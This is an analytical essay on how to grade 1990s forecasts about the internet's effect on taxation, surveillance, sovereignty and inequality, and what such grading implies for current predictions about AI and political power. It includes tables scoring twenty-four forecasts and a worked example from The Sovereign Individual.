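# Scoring 1990s Forecasts about the Internet and State Power, and What the Scores Say about AI Predictions

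## What was forecast in the 1990s and why it bears on AI

In the 1990s, as the internet opened to the public, lawyers, bankers, activists, economists and journalists forecast what digital networks would do to governments and the people living under them. Some expected states to lose the ability to tax, police speech or control money. Others thought governments would cope, and some cared less about the state than about who would get rich. Three decades later, many of these forecasts can be checked against what happened. Writers now make similar forecasts about artificial intelligence, a few of them with the 1990s books in mind, and the older record offers some evidence of how well people reason about a new technology's effects on political power.

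### The internet between 1993 and 1997

The forecasters wrote about a network that hardly anyone used. The World Bank's *Internet users for the World* (2024) puts the share of the world's people online at 0.18% in 1993, 0.68% in 1995 and 2.04% in 1997. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 76%, or 6.3 billion people, are now online.

The World Wide Web, the system of linked pages that most people came to mean by "the internet", was newer still. *Web Growth Summary* (Gray, 1996) reports 130 web sites in June 1993, 23,500 in June 1995 and an estimated 650,000 in January 1997. It also reports that the Web's share of traffic on NSFNET, the main internet backbone in the United States, rose from 0.5% in June 1993 to 23.9% in March 1995. The US government paid for NSFNET through its National Science Foundation until commercial carriers took over the backbone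 in April 1995. Claims made in 1996 that governments had no hold on the network therefore came the year after one government gave up the part it ran.

Even in the United States, which was well ahead of most countries, most people had not seen the Web in 1995. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Internet and Tech*, 42% of American adults that year had never heard of the internet. A 1995 survey of 4,005 people, published as the Pew Research Center's *Americans Going Online…Explosive Growth, Uncertain Destinations*, found that 3% of Americans had ever signed on to the Web. Of those who went online, 8% had bought something there in the previous month, and only 32% said they would miss the service "a lot". By October 1996, the Pew Research Center found, 73% of online users had tried the Web, up from 21% in 1995.

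In the 1995 survey, online users had much the same party loyalties as everyone else and were, if anything, a little more supportive of government regulation of business. A decade later, the Pew Internet Project's *Internet Status 2005* described early adopters who "wanted to topple all manner of institutions", which overstates the mood if applied to early users in general. Hostility to government was strongest among a small group of programmers, writers and investors, who produced several of the best-known forecasts.

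The forecasters had little evidence beyond steep growth curves. Almost nobody yet shopped, banked or ran a business online, and no tax office or court had much experience of people who did. The curves could support a forecast that the network would spread, but there was almost no data for predicting what governments would do once it had.

### Encryption, digital cash and governments

Two inventions led writers to connect computer networks with the power of the state. The older was public-key encryption, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman devised in the mid-1970s. Until then, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand. With public-key encryption, each person has a pair of mathematically linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can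 read it. Two strangers can therefore exchange messages over a tapped line without the eavesdropper learning what they say. The holder can also use the private key to produce a digital signature, which anyone can check and, in practice, nobody else can forge.

The cryptographer David Chaum built on this to design electronic money. *Protecting Privacy with Electronic Cash*, an explanation from the period, describes his approach as three layers: encryption hides what a message contains, anonymous messaging hides who sent it, and electronic money lets people pay one another over a network with the privacy of notes and coins. To make a "coin", the customer's computer generates a long random serial number and disguises it by multiplying it by a secret factor. The bank takes a dollar from the customer's account and signs the disguised number. The customer then divides out the factor, which leaves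 a valid bank signature on a serial number the bank has never seen. When a shop hands the coin in, the bank can check its signature and make sure that nobody has spent the coin before, but it cannot tell which customer withdrew it. The shop has no such privacy, because it has to present the coins at its bank, whose records show its takings. Chaum's cash would therefore have been of limited use for evading tax.

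Some people wanted to go much further, and Timothy May, a former Intel physicist, made the boldest case in *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*. He wrote it for a 1988 cryptography conference and later read it aloud at the first meeting of the Cypherpunks, a group of programmers who promoted encryption as a defence against governments, according to *crypto anarchy*, an online history of the movement. May predicted that people would trade and sign contracts over untraceable connections without learning each other's legal names, and that this would change governments' ability to regulate and tax. He granted that criminals would use the system and that states would try to stop it, but he thought the states would fail.

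The same technology could also help governments collect taxes. In *E-Money (That's What I Want)*, published in Wired in December 1994, the journalist Steven Levy thought the choice between anonymous and traceable electronic money was still open. He pointed out that electronic payments pass through computers, so "traceability [is] the course of least resistance", and anonymity has to be designed in. One reader's posting to the Cypherpunks mailing list, *E-Money* (1994), picked out a passage in which a manager at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, described a planned "Golden Eagle" return, for which the government would gather a person's financial records itself and work out the tax due. In another passage, which Elon University keeps in its collection of 1990s predictions, Levy described a world where all money is electronic and traceable as "the most potent crime-fighting weapon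 in history". Digital money could weaken or strengthen governments, depending on which design the banks adopted and the law allowed.

Nobody could settle that by observation, because digital cash barely existed. *Money Creators*, American Banker's mid-1990s profile of Chaum, reported that his company DigiCash was still running its "Ecash" as a pilot. At the company's headquarters, Levy tried to buy a soda with a digital wallet, but the vending machine was out of order. When Levy asked a spokesman for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, about electronic cash, the spokesman laughed. He called back some days later to confirm that the Fed was doing nothing about it.

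### Some terms

State power means a government's ability to make rules, collect taxes, watch people and enforce its decisions in its territory. A government has a good deal of state power if its tax office can find out what a resident earns and take the tax he owes from his bank account if he refuses to pay.

Exit means moving oneself, one's money or one's business out of a state's reach. The economist Albert Hirschman popularized the term in 1970, contrasting it with "voice", which means staying and complaining. Ross Ulbricht, who ran the online drug market Silk Road, saw his site as this kind of exit. American Affairs' *No Exit Opportunities* recounts that he assigned his customers readings in libertarian philosophy.

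An intermediary is a company between users and the network through which a state can enforce rules, such as an internet provider, a bank, a platform or a chip maker. For example, a government that cannot enforce its laws against a foreign gambling site can still order banks at home to refuse payments to the site.

A forecast is a statement about what will happen. May's expectation that ten more years of faster computers would make his anonymous markets "essentially unstoppable" is a forecast, unlike his closing call to readers to rise up, which is a slogan.

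A forecaster's hit rate is the share of their gradable claims that turned out right. A claim is gradable if it is precise enough to score. A forecaster who got five of twenty gradable claims right has a hit rate of 25%, regardless of how many vaguer claims they made.

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a forecaster states match how often the events happen. If she gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance and about seventy occur, she is well calibrated. Most 1990s forecasters gave no probabilities and tended to write that something "will" happen, so nobody can work out their calibration.

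### The camps

Davidson and Rees-Mogg (1997) made the most sweeping forecast that the state would wither, in *The Sovereign Individual*. James Dale Davidson was an American anti-tax activist who sold investment newsletters, and William Rees-Mogg had edited The Times of London and sat in the House of Lords. According to a Kirkus review from the same year, they reasoned that people would move assets across borders electronically, which would make taxation impossible, and that states unable to tax would cease to exist. The reviewer found some of the book penetrating and some of it appalling, and complained that it treated government as only a machine for war and revenue. May belongs in the same group, as does John Perry Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead and co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who told governments in a 1996 declaration that they had no authority over cyberspace.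 Walter Wriston, a former head of Citicorp, was more moderate. He argued in *The Twilight of Sovereignty* (1992) that fast-moving information and capital would discipline governments and reduce their freedom of action.

Several academics disagreed with them and expected the state to adapt. The law professor Jack Goldsmith argued in 1998 that people online are still in some territory, where a court can reach them or the companies they rely on. Lawrence Lessig, also a law professor, warned in 1999 that software can regulate behaviour as law does, and that commerce and government would together make the network easier to control. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye argued that information flows into a world that states have already organised, and that states would continue to shape its effects.

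In "The Long Boom", a 1997 cover story in Wired, Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden sketched decades of worldwide growth and general prosperity driven by new technology and open markets. The economists Robert Frank and Philip Cook took a gloomier view of incomes in *The Winner-Take-All Society* (1995). They argued that technology lets the best performers in a field serve a far larger market, so small differences in talent bring enormous differences in pay.

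The camps overlap. Davidson and Rees-Mogg also expected incomes to diverge sharply, and they welcomed the prospect. A writer could therefore be right about inequality and wrong about the state in the same chapter, which is a reason to score each claim separately instead of judging whole books.

### Why people consult the record now

Current predictions about AI resemble those made about the internet in the 1990s. Some writers expect AI to free capable individuals from large institutions, others expect it to strengthen governments, and others expect a few companies to end up with the power. Gina Neff (2024), for instance, argues that AI centralises power and erodes public oversight. The sales language recurs too. Kate Flach, in TIME's *What 1990s Internet History Tells Us About the AI Boom* (2025), recalls that Bill Gates warned in 1996 of poor, rural and minority communities being "left behind"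 without computers. AI companies now use the same phrase about firms and workers. But she notes that technology companies in the 1990s courted households with talk of leisure and learning, whereas AI companies have concentrated on selling to business.

A more direct link is that people who build and fund AI still read *The Sovereign Individual*. Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and Palantir and backed OpenAI, has called it the most influential book he has read, according to the sociologists Gane and Burrows (2026) in *Sociology and the Politics of AI*. RadicalxChange's *Sovereign Nonsense*, a hostile account, lists the investor Balaji Srinivasan among its admirers, along with a less enthusiastic Marc Andreessen, whose venture firm is a large investor in AI. By 2022 the book was near the top of Amazon's best-seller charts, as Glen Weyl and Jaron Lanier (2022) noted in an essay urging readers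 to resist it. Tony Blair's former communications director, Alastair Campbell, was a more unexpected reader, and called it "the most important book you've never heard of", according to Rhodes (2021) in *The march of the sovereign individuals*.

Thiel wrote the preface to the 2020 edition. He concedes that Davidson and Rees-Mogg missed some things, "above all, the rise of China", and that China has crushed Hong Kong, which they had held up as a model for the coming age. He thinks this raises the stakes but does not refute them. He writes that the remaining contest is between AI, which could let a central authority run an entire economy, and cryptography, which could disperse power: "If AI is communist, crypto is libertarian." He also objects to looking for the book's mistakes, which he thinks people do to reassure themselves that careful thought about the future is pointless.

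He is partly right. A list of misses compiled by an opponent proves little, but so does a list of hits compiled by an admirer, such as Erik Torenberg's *The Sovereign Individual Investment Thesis*, which credits *The Sovereign Individual* with predicting the iPhone, crypto and rising inequality. Thiel himself gives a reason to check the forecasts. In a talk transcribed as Mind Matters' *Peter Thiel at COSM* (2021), he recalled that in 1969 people expected computers to concentrate power in a few large companies and governments, and that by 1999 they expected the reverse. His history is too simple, since Levy reported both expectations in 1994. Still, if informed opinion about the same technology can change that much in thirty years, the confidence of people writing about AI today is weak evidence that they are right.

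Gane and Burrows doubt that accuracy is the right question to ask about the book. They read it as a programme that matters because it gets wealthy readers to build the world it describes, though they accept that its direct influence is hard to establish. If they are right, some of the forecasts may have come true partly because powerful people believed them. That would help explain why an event happened, but it would not change whether governments lost the power to tax, which can be checked.

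The 1990s forecasts are old enough to compare with what happened. Davidson and Rees-Mogg named 2025 as the year by which the failure of very large states would be evident. Most current forecasts about AI and political order cannot be scored now, because they concern future years or give no date.

How much the 1990s forecasts about the internet bear on AI depends on why the wrong ones failed. The internet carries messages between people, while AI does work that people used to do, so a writer who was wrong about the first may be right about the second. Mistakes about the technology itself, such as how soon anonymous cash would be cheap and easy to use, have almost no bearing on AI. Mistakes about governments would be more relevant, because a forecaster can make them about any technology. For example, forecasters might have understood the internet well enough but assumed that officials would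 not respond, or overlooked the banks and internet providers through which officials could act.

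## Choosing which forecasts to grade

The choice of which 1990s forecasts to grade can determine the result, even if the grading is fair.

### How selection distorts the record

The forecasts that people still quote mostly turned out very well or very badly. Quartz, looking back at the mid-1990s, leads with Bill Gates's "wallet PC", a pocket computer much like a smartphone, and the astronomer Clifford Stoll's scepticism about the internet. Far fewer people remember Dave Chalk, whom Book and Frontani (2002) quote as an industry expert in *Forecasting the Internet*. Chalk said in 1995 that 5% of retail purchases would be online by the end of the decade. The US share did not pass 5% until the early 2010s, so he was right about the direction but more than ten years early. Most forecasts probably fall between these extremes, as his did, and are rarely quoted.

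Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that a correct forecast of an extreme event may even be a sign of poor judgment. Extreme events are rare and their early signs are unreliable, so a careful forecaster keeps her estimates close to the average and seldom predicts such an event, even when one is coming. A forecaster who overreacts to every promising sign predicts them often and is usually wrong, but he is more likely to have predicted the one that happens. Denrell and Fang derived this from a formal model and found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in professional forecasts. Someone who searches 1990s writing for a forecast of bitcoin will therefore tend to find a writer who also predicted many things that never happened.

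People enjoy famous misses too much to check them. In a well-known story, Western Union turned down Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent in 1876 after an internal committee called the device "hardly more than a toy". Elon University reprints the committee's report with a warning that some people doubt it. The report was made up. Wondermark's *True Stuff* describes a search for the original that found no mention of it in newspapers from 1876 to 1900 and no matching text in any document up to 1950.

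Selection also affects more careful work. Elon University's *2005-2011 Predictions for Digital Life 2020* (2020) revisits eight predictions from four of the university's own surveys of experts, nine of whom were interviewed again. In 2011, 51% of those surveyed had said that technology firms would protect users from government interference by 2020. On this question the summary quotes only Stowe Boyd, whom it credits with foreseeing that firms and governments would often work together. This gives readers a better impression of the experts' foresight than the vote supports.

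Telling people that examples are selective does not seem to help much. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* describes an experiment in which participants read about successful companies whose founders had all dropped out of college, or had all graduated, and then bet on a new company. Participants acknowledged that the examples were biased, but those who had read about dropouts were still 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a company founded by a dropout than those who had read about graduates.

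### Four ways to choose

One remedy is to choose the sources in advance and grade every forecast in them, including the dull ones. Bryce Space and Technology did this for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, which wanted at least 400 long-range forecasts from 17 documents. Arb Research's study of three science fiction writers also started with a fixed group of authors. This method can produce a real hit rate, but only for the chosen sources. Open Philanthropy took its 17 documents from governments, industry bodies and strategic analysis firms, so we can learn little from the result about forecasts by activists or bestselling authors.

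A grader can also use a list that somebody else drew up, preferably before the outcomes were known. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 technical innovations that they thought likely by the end of the century. Open Philanthropy recounts that Richard Albright later had eight experts judge all 100, so he could not leave out the embarrassing ones. But Kahn and Wiener had still chosen the mix of subjects, which strongly affected the overall score. Albright reports in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than 50%. A list with more forecasts about computers would have made the same two men look like better forecasters.

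Opinion polls also supply such lists. In 1998 Gallup and USA Today asked 1,055 Americans about life in 2025. According to KSL's *Americans in 1998 tried to predict 2025. Here's what they got right* (2025), the public correctly expected a Black president and legal gay marriage, and wrongly expected a woman president and a cure for cancer. The pollsters chose their questions before anyone knew the answers, but they asked about what interested newspaper readers in 1998, which may not have included tax or encryption.

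Choosing the best-known works is easier, and it shows whether the arguments that people acted on and still cite were any good. Dan Luu's comparison of futurists also concentrates on well-known names. But the hit rate for famous works may not hold for forecasts in general. It may be lower because bold claims attract readers, or higher because readers forget authors whose boldest claims failed, and nobody can say in advance which effect is larger.

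One famous miss does not prove that the forecaster reasoned badly. *What Next?* (Etheredge, 1997) retells an example that the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool used to explain why. If three outcomes have probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, a sensible forecaster names the last one but should expect to be wrong, because the other two have a combined probability of 0.6.

The remaining method is to pair forecasts that contradict each other. Both writers face the same question at about the same time, so a difference in their success is evidence about their reasoning. The overall hit rate doesn't measure skill, because it is always 50% if exactly one forecast in each pair must come true. Good pairs are also hard to find. Book and Frontani report that John Perry Barlow thought censorship of the internet was technically impossible. They also quote Stewart Baker, who expected foreign governments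 to "search quite unapologetically for ways to control it". These forecasts don't contradict each other, because both men would be right if governments searched for ways to control the network and failed.

### The Elon and Pew study

The most systematic collection of early internet forecasts grew out of a study of telephone forecasts. In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), Pool and his students gathered 186 predictions about the telephone's effects, made over 65 years, and asked which had been good and why. Book and Frontani report his conclusion that the best forecasters considered the technology and the market together. Most of the forecasts had little market analysis behind them. Pool also found that the people who expected the telephone to defeat crime were journalists and reformers, not telephone engineers or the police.

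According to the Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I*, Lee Rainie, who directed Pew's internet project, suggested in 2001 that Elon University repeat the exercise for the internet. Constance Book and Michael Frontani did so with twelve students and funding from Pew. They concentrated on 1993 to 1995, because Pool had found that people stop making visionary forecasts once a technology is common in homes. Their main sources were The New York Times and Wired, along with Time, Newsweek, other large newspapers and Nicholas Negroponte's book *Being Digital* (1995). They searched a news database for words such as "predict" and "forecast" near "internet" or "information superhighway", and collected 244 statements.

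They recorded who made each statement and what it was about, and sorted the statements into four types that Pool had used: how people would use the internet, how a particular use would change society, how wide use in general would change society, and everything else. Compared with Pool's telephone forecasts, the internet forecasts dealt somewhat more with uses and less with changes in society as a whole.

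The 244 statements fell under nine themes: society, the economy, content, security and privacy, infrastructure, hardware and software, a smaller world, schools, and the professions. Few were about governments. Michael Dertouzos of MIT thought international boundaries might lose their meaning, because people in China and Iraq were already talking to Americans without their governments' knowledge. Negroponte did not expect "a bit police". Book and Frontani found few forecasts about security and privacy, and most of those they quote are about junk messages or quarrels in discussion groups.

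Book and Frontani also listed what the forecasters had missed, which Pool had not done. Nobody foresaw the financial crisis of the US Postal Service, the success of parcel delivery firms or the collapse of companies' long-distance phone bills. Only one statement concerned internet service providers, which most Americans used to reach the network by 2002. Only Esther Dyson, a technology analyst, thought that people would want middlemen when they bought things online. These last two gaps bear on state power because both concern intermediaries. However, the 244 statements came from the press, and specialists may have discussed intermediaries elsewhere. In the same list, Book and Frontani mistakenly count only one reference to spam, although they quote several earlier.

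They concluded that "the successful predictions far outweigh what is absent," but they say that they did not try to grade the forecasts and that most were too loosely worded to measure. More importantly, they compared the successes with the omissions and left out the forecasts that were wrong. Negroponte, for example, guessed that a billion people would be online by 2000, and the actual number was well under half of that. One engineer thought that widespread spam would destroy the network. Some of the 244 forecasters were certainly right, but nobody knows what share.

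### Drawing a random sample

A larger collection could answer that question for at least some forecasts. In 2003 Janna Anderson and 65 Elon students built a database that holds more than 4,200 statements made by 1,000 people from 1990 to 1995, according to Elon University's *Early 1990s Internet Predictions Database*. They spent a month listing 200 prominent "Internet personalities" and eight months searching for their predictions. They also kept any other predictions they came across, and drew on nearly 500 publications in all. They did not mark the statements right or wrong because they thought it was too soon.

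The website steers visitors towards memorable entries, for instance through *The Top 25 Brief But Biting Internet Quotes of 1990-1995*. Anderson (2005), in *Imagining the Internet*, devotes one chapter to predicted deaths, including those of taxes, big corporations and political parties, and part of another to statements that were "off the beam". A random sample would avoid favouring memorable statements. Elon University's *Understanding Search Fields in the Early '90s Predictions Database* explains that each statement has a topic and a subtopic. To study government and privacy, a researcher could take everything under Jurisdiction/Control, Privacy/Surveillance, Censorship/Free Speech, Security/Encryption, Government, Tax Issues and E-cash. Because each statement appears under only one subtopic, even if it fits several, the researcher would also need to search the other sections for words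 such as "tax" and "encryption".

The researcher would next remove entries that are not forecasts. The students looked for cue words that included "should", "may", "dream" and "I fear", so the database contains wishes and worries as well as predictions. She would need to write down a rule for excluding these before checking how anything turned out. She would then number the remaining statements and have a computer pick a set number at random from each subtopic, so that the small ones are still represented. Gates and Negroponte are over-represented because they wrote whole books of predictions, and a limit of one statement per person would correct this. Statements too vague to mark should stay in the count, because their share is itself a finding.

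With 100 gradable claims, a hit rate of around 50% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. It would cover only forecasts that prominent people, mostly Americans, published before 1996, which excludes Barlow's declaration, *The Sovereign Individual* and most of the academic replies to them.

### The twenty-four forecasts

The table includes each forecast either because it is prominent or because it contrasts with a prominent one. Grading them is a way to test kinds of reasoning, but it cannot show how often 1990s forecasters were right. Nine come from *The Sovereign Individual*, which weakens the sample statistically, but few other books made so many distinct claims about the state.

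Several of the forecasters are new to this report. The economist Milton Friedman talked about electronic cash in a 1999 interview. The Economist ran a cover story on "the disappearing taxpayer" in 1997, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, set out its approach to taxing electronic commerce in 1998. Eric Hughes, a co-founder of the Cypherpunks, wrote *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* in 1993. Baker, whom Book and Frontani describe only as an industry expert, had been the top lawyer at the National Security Agency, the US electronic spying agency. David Brin, a science fiction writer, published *The Transparent Society* in 1998, and the social critic Jeremy Rifkin published *The End of Work* in 1995. May's manifesto dates from 1988, but most of its readers first saw it in the 1990s.

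| Field | Author and year | Forecast in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Wriston, 1992 | Mobile information and capital will narrow governments' freedom of action |
| Sovereignty | Barlow, 1996 | Governments will be unable to enforce their laws online |
| Sovereignty | Davidson and Rees-Mogg, 1997 | The failure of very large states will be evident by 2025 |
| Sovereignty | Davidson and Rees-Mogg, 1997 | Governments will compete for residents as firms compete for customers |
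| Sovereignty | Goldsmith, 1998 | States will regulate the internet through people and companies in their territory |
| Sovereignty | Keohane and Nye, 1998 | States will continue to shape the effects of information flows |
| Taxation and money | Davidson and Rees-Mogg, 1997 | States will lose the ability to tax mobile high earners |
| Taxation and money | Davidson and Rees-Mogg, 1997 | Private digital money will displace national currencies |
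| Taxation and money | Davidson and Rees-Mogg, 1997 | Welfare states will collapse as revenue falls |
| Taxation and money | The Economist, 1997 | Mobile income will be harder to tax, so the burden will shift to what cannot move |
| Taxation and money | OECD, 1998 | Governments can tax electronic commerce under existing principles |
| Taxation and money | Friedman, 1999 | Reliable, anonymous electronic cash will soon arrive and help to shrink government |
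| Surveillance | May, 1988 | States will fail to stop untraceable communication and trade |
| Surveillance | Hughes, 1993 | Encryption will spread worldwide and bring anonymous payments with it |
| Surveillance | Baker, 1994 | The biggest threat to privacy will be what people reveal willingly |
| Surveillance | Davidson and Rees-Mogg, 1997 | Encryption will put private dealings beyond governments' reach |
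| Surveillance | Brin, 1998 | Surveillance will become cheap and universal, whatever the law forbids |
| Surveillance | Lessig, 1999 | Commerce and government will make the network easier to control |
| Inequality | Frank and Cook, 1995 | Technology will concentrate pay among top performers |
| Inequality | Rifkin, 1995 | Machines will replace workers faster than new jobs appear |
| Inequality | Schwartz and Leyden, 1997 | Technology and open markets will bring decades of growth and general prosperity |
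| Inequality | Davidson and Rees-Mogg, 1997 | Incomes will grow more unequal within countries and more equal between them |
| Inequality | Davidson and Rees-Mogg, 1997 | Piecework will replace steady jobs |
| Inequality | Davidson and Rees-Mogg, 1997 | People who lose out will turn to nationalism and against the new technology |

Only five of the twenty-four forecasts in the table first appeared between 1990 and 1995, so even a perfect random sample from the Elon database would miss most of the arguments that people now cite when they write about AI. The table's weakness is that anyone who picks forecasts today already knows roughly how they turned out, and a different choice of six in any field could change that field's score.

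## Turning a forecast into claims and marking them

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 86% of his forecasts for 2009 as right or nearly right. The programmer Dan Luu puts Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%. They disagree about some facts, but much of the gap comes from which forecasts they count, how literally they read them and how they treat things that happened late. Every grader has to make these choices, but she can make them before she knows the answers and write them down, so that others can see what the score depends on.

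### Copying and splitting

The grader first copies the forecaster's exact words, with enough of the surrounding text to show what they meant. In 1949 the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein wrote that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years. Arb Research marked this wrong, and a reader objected that Sputnik went up only eight years later. The reader then checked his own copy of the book and found that Heinlein had been writing about hospitals on the Moon for old people. This made it much more likely that Heinlein meant travel for the general public, as Arb had assumed.

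Next she splits the passage into claims that she can mark separately. How she splits it can change the score. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer who graded his predictions for Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) marked the part about intelligent roads false and the part about local roads true, then asked why they counted as two predictions. Treating the passage as a single claim would lower its score from 50% to zero.

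Kurzweil's count of his forecasts has changed. Early in 2010 he told a critic that his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contained 108 forecasts for 2009, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). By October he counted 147. Armstrong split the same forecasts into 172.

Splitting a forecast finely also lets a forecaster collect many marks for one idea. A reader of Armstrong's results pointed out that someone could state the expected growth of computing power as one forecast or as a thousand, nearly all of which would succeed or fail together. A workable rule is to separate statements when one could come true without the other, but to count them once if a single development would settle them all. Under this rule, Kurzweil still gets a point for predicting that local roads would still be conventional, and only a baseline can correct for that.

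### Fixing the test before looking up the answer

For each claim, the grader now writes down a date and an indicator, meaning the number or event that will decide the mark. She does this before looking up the outcome, because otherwise she would be tempted to choose an indicator that fits it. Kurzweil forecast that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009, and he defends the forecast by pointing to image sensors and other devices with stacked layers. John Rennie, who wrote the IEEE Spectrum article, replies that such chips were a niche product, citing a market survey that expected them to have only about 6% of the market outside memory chips even by 2015. If someone had defined "common use" in 1999 as "more than half of all chips sold", the two men would have had little to dispute.

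Some forecasts are too vague to mark with any indicator. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed long-range forecasts for Open Philanthropy, gives the example of a 1964 forecast that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Given how the internet grew, the answer depends on whether "wide access" means thousands of people, millions or billions. He adds that a grader can still mark a vague forecast if every reasonable reading gives the same answer. Even a precise forecast can be hard to mark if the data are missing. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the researchers who checked it found two sources with figures for other years and none for 2000.

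For forecasts about the state, the more common problem is that the easy indicator measures something slightly different from what was forecast. Tax revenue as a share of national income is easy to look up, but it can fall because voters wanted lower taxes, so a fall would not prove that the government had lost the ability to tax.

Many of the twenty-four forecasts also lack a date. Arb had the same problem with its science fiction writers. It usually gave an undated forecast the average time horizon of the same author's dated ones, according to *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* by Holden Karnofsky, who requested the study while co-head of Open Philanthropy. Such an average makes sense for an author with hundreds of forecasts, but not for one with two or three. A simpler rule for the twenty-four is to judge each claim at the author's date if there is one, and otherwise as of the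 end of 2025. That gives even the latest forecasts, from 1999, about 26 years to come true, and 2025 is the year Davidson and Rees-Mogg chose. If an undated forecast has failed by then, the mark is provisional, because the event may still happen.

The grader should judge how things stood on the chosen date and ignore earlier or later moments that suit the forecast better. For this reason, Armstrong told volunteers in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, a later round of grading, to ignore recent effects of the covid pandemic.

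Forecasters who miss a date often say they were right, but early. If missing the date never counts against a forecast, a forecast of anything that eventually happens can't be wrong. Kurzweil counts several forecasts for 2009 as "essentially correct" because they were "only a few years away", and says he had specified decades and not years. This is an odd defence from someone who explains in the same essay that he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing.

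On the other hand, a forecaster who is off by one year in a thirty-year forecast has done well. So a claim that came true late gets half credit if the delay was no more than a quarter of the period the forecast covered, and nothing if it was longer. A claim that has not come true gets nothing, however promising the trend. A 1997 forecast for 2025 could still earn half credit if the event happens by 2032. Dave Chalk's 1995 forecast about online shopping could be only about a year late, and it missed that limit, so it scores nothing. The quarter is arbitrary, and anyone who prefers another fraction can use it to rescore the dates.

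Finally, the scorer has to choose a baseline, a simple rival forecast that a good forecaster should beat. She has to do this before checking the outcome, or she can always pick a baseline that the forecaster beat. Muehlhauser suggests a poll of educated people taken when the forecast was made, or a straight line drawn through the earlier data. Suitable polls from the 1990s are rare, so the baseline will usually be "no change" or "the trend of the time continues". "No change" also predicts that local roads will be conventional in ten years, so Kurzweil's success with that forecast isn't evidence of good judgment. This baseline is often hard to beat in politics, because most governments keep most of their powers from one decade to the next.

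### Giving the marks

A claim gets 2 if it came true, 1 if the result was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it failed. A result is ambiguous when reasonable readings of the claim lead to different answers. A claim is ungradable and gets no mark if no outcome could contradict it or if nobody can find a usable indicator for it.

The words "may" and "could" make many claims impossible to grade. Arb gave full marks to a remark that computers' power to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest". Luu would have declined to mark it, since the writer could not have been wrong. Luu's rule is better, because otherwise forecasters can raise their scores by hedging.

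Along with the mark, the grader records whether the forecaster was right about the direction of change, its size, its date and its cause. The cause matters because people use old forecasts as evidence for the theory behind them. Luu points out that a forecast that something will happen for a given reason is, strictly, false if it happens for another reason, though he gave his futurists credit in such cases. Recording the cause separately lets the grader give that credit without treating the forecast as evidence for a theory that had nothing to do with the outcome.

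A second person should then mark the same claims, using the same indicators and dates, without seeing the original marks or, where possible, the forecaster's name. The two markers should publish their disagreements as well as an average. A high rate of agreement can mislead, because two people who each mark 70% of claims wrong and 30% right at random will agree on about 58% of them. Only one person has marked the twenty-four forecasts, so the reasons for a disputed mark deserve more attention than the number.

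### The "cybereconomy" of 2025

A passage near the start of *The Sovereign Individual* shows how much these rules matter. Davidson and Rees-Mogg wrote that by 2025 the "cybereconomy" would have "many millions of participants", some of them "as rich as Bill Gates, worth over $10 billion each". The "cyberpoor" might be people who earned less than $200,000 a year. The cybereconomy would have no welfare, no taxes and no government, and it "could well be" a greater economic phenomenon than China over the next thirty years.

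They did not define the cybereconomy, but the surrounding pages are about business done over computer networks. The indicators are therefore how many people do such business, how rich its most successful owners are, and whether governments tax it, regulate it and pay benefits to people who work in it.

| Claim about 2025 | What happened | Mark | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many millions take part | Billions of people are online, and a large share of them buy, sell or work there | 2 | Right |
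| Some are worth over $10 billion | Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg are each worth well over $100 billion | 2 | Right |
| An income under $200,000 counts as poor | The authors wrote "may" | Ungradable | None |
| No welfare | States pay pensions and benefits to people who work online | 0 | Right |
| No taxes | Governments tax online sales, profits and wages | 0 | Right |
| No government | Courts and regulators enforce rules against online companies | 0 | Right |
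| A greater phenomenon than China | The authors wrote "could well be" | Ungradable | None |

Both successful forecasts were easy to make. Well over 100 million people were already online when the book came out, and the number was rising fast. Gates, the authors' yardstick, already had far more than $10 billion. Both forecasts were right about the direction but much too low, even after adjusting the $10 billion for inflation, which makes it about $20 billion today.

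Davidson and Rees-Mogg were less accurate about what caused the fortunes. They expected the ablest people to grow rich partly by moving their money beyond the reach of tax collectors, where it would compound faster. Bezos and Zuckerberg instead grew rich by owning shares in American companies that are subject to American courts and taxes.

The claim about the "cyberpoor" would have been hard to mark even without the word "may", because an admirer and a critic could each choose the reading they liked. Taken literally, the claim is almost bound to be true, because poor people do earn less than $200,000. But the authors evidently meant that an income of $200,000 would look small in the cybereconomy. That seems false, because most people who make a living online earn far less.

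The grader has even more room when she decides where to split the passage. All the hit rates below rest on the same facts.

| How the grader splits the passage | Right | Gradable | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One claim: a huge online economy will exist outside the reach of states | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Every firm statement separately, plus the "cyberpoor" read as a firm claim | 2 | 6 | 33% |
| Every firm statement separately | 2 | 5 | 40% |
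| Welfare, taxes and government as one claim | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| The same, but with "as rich as Bill Gates" and "over $10 billion" as two claims | 3 | 4 | 75% |

The result also depends on where she starts copying. In the sentence before this passage, cyberspace "promises to be" home to the world's largest economy by the 2010s. If she includes that claim, she must decide whether a shop that takes orders by email belongs to the cybereconomy, and the result will depend on her decision.

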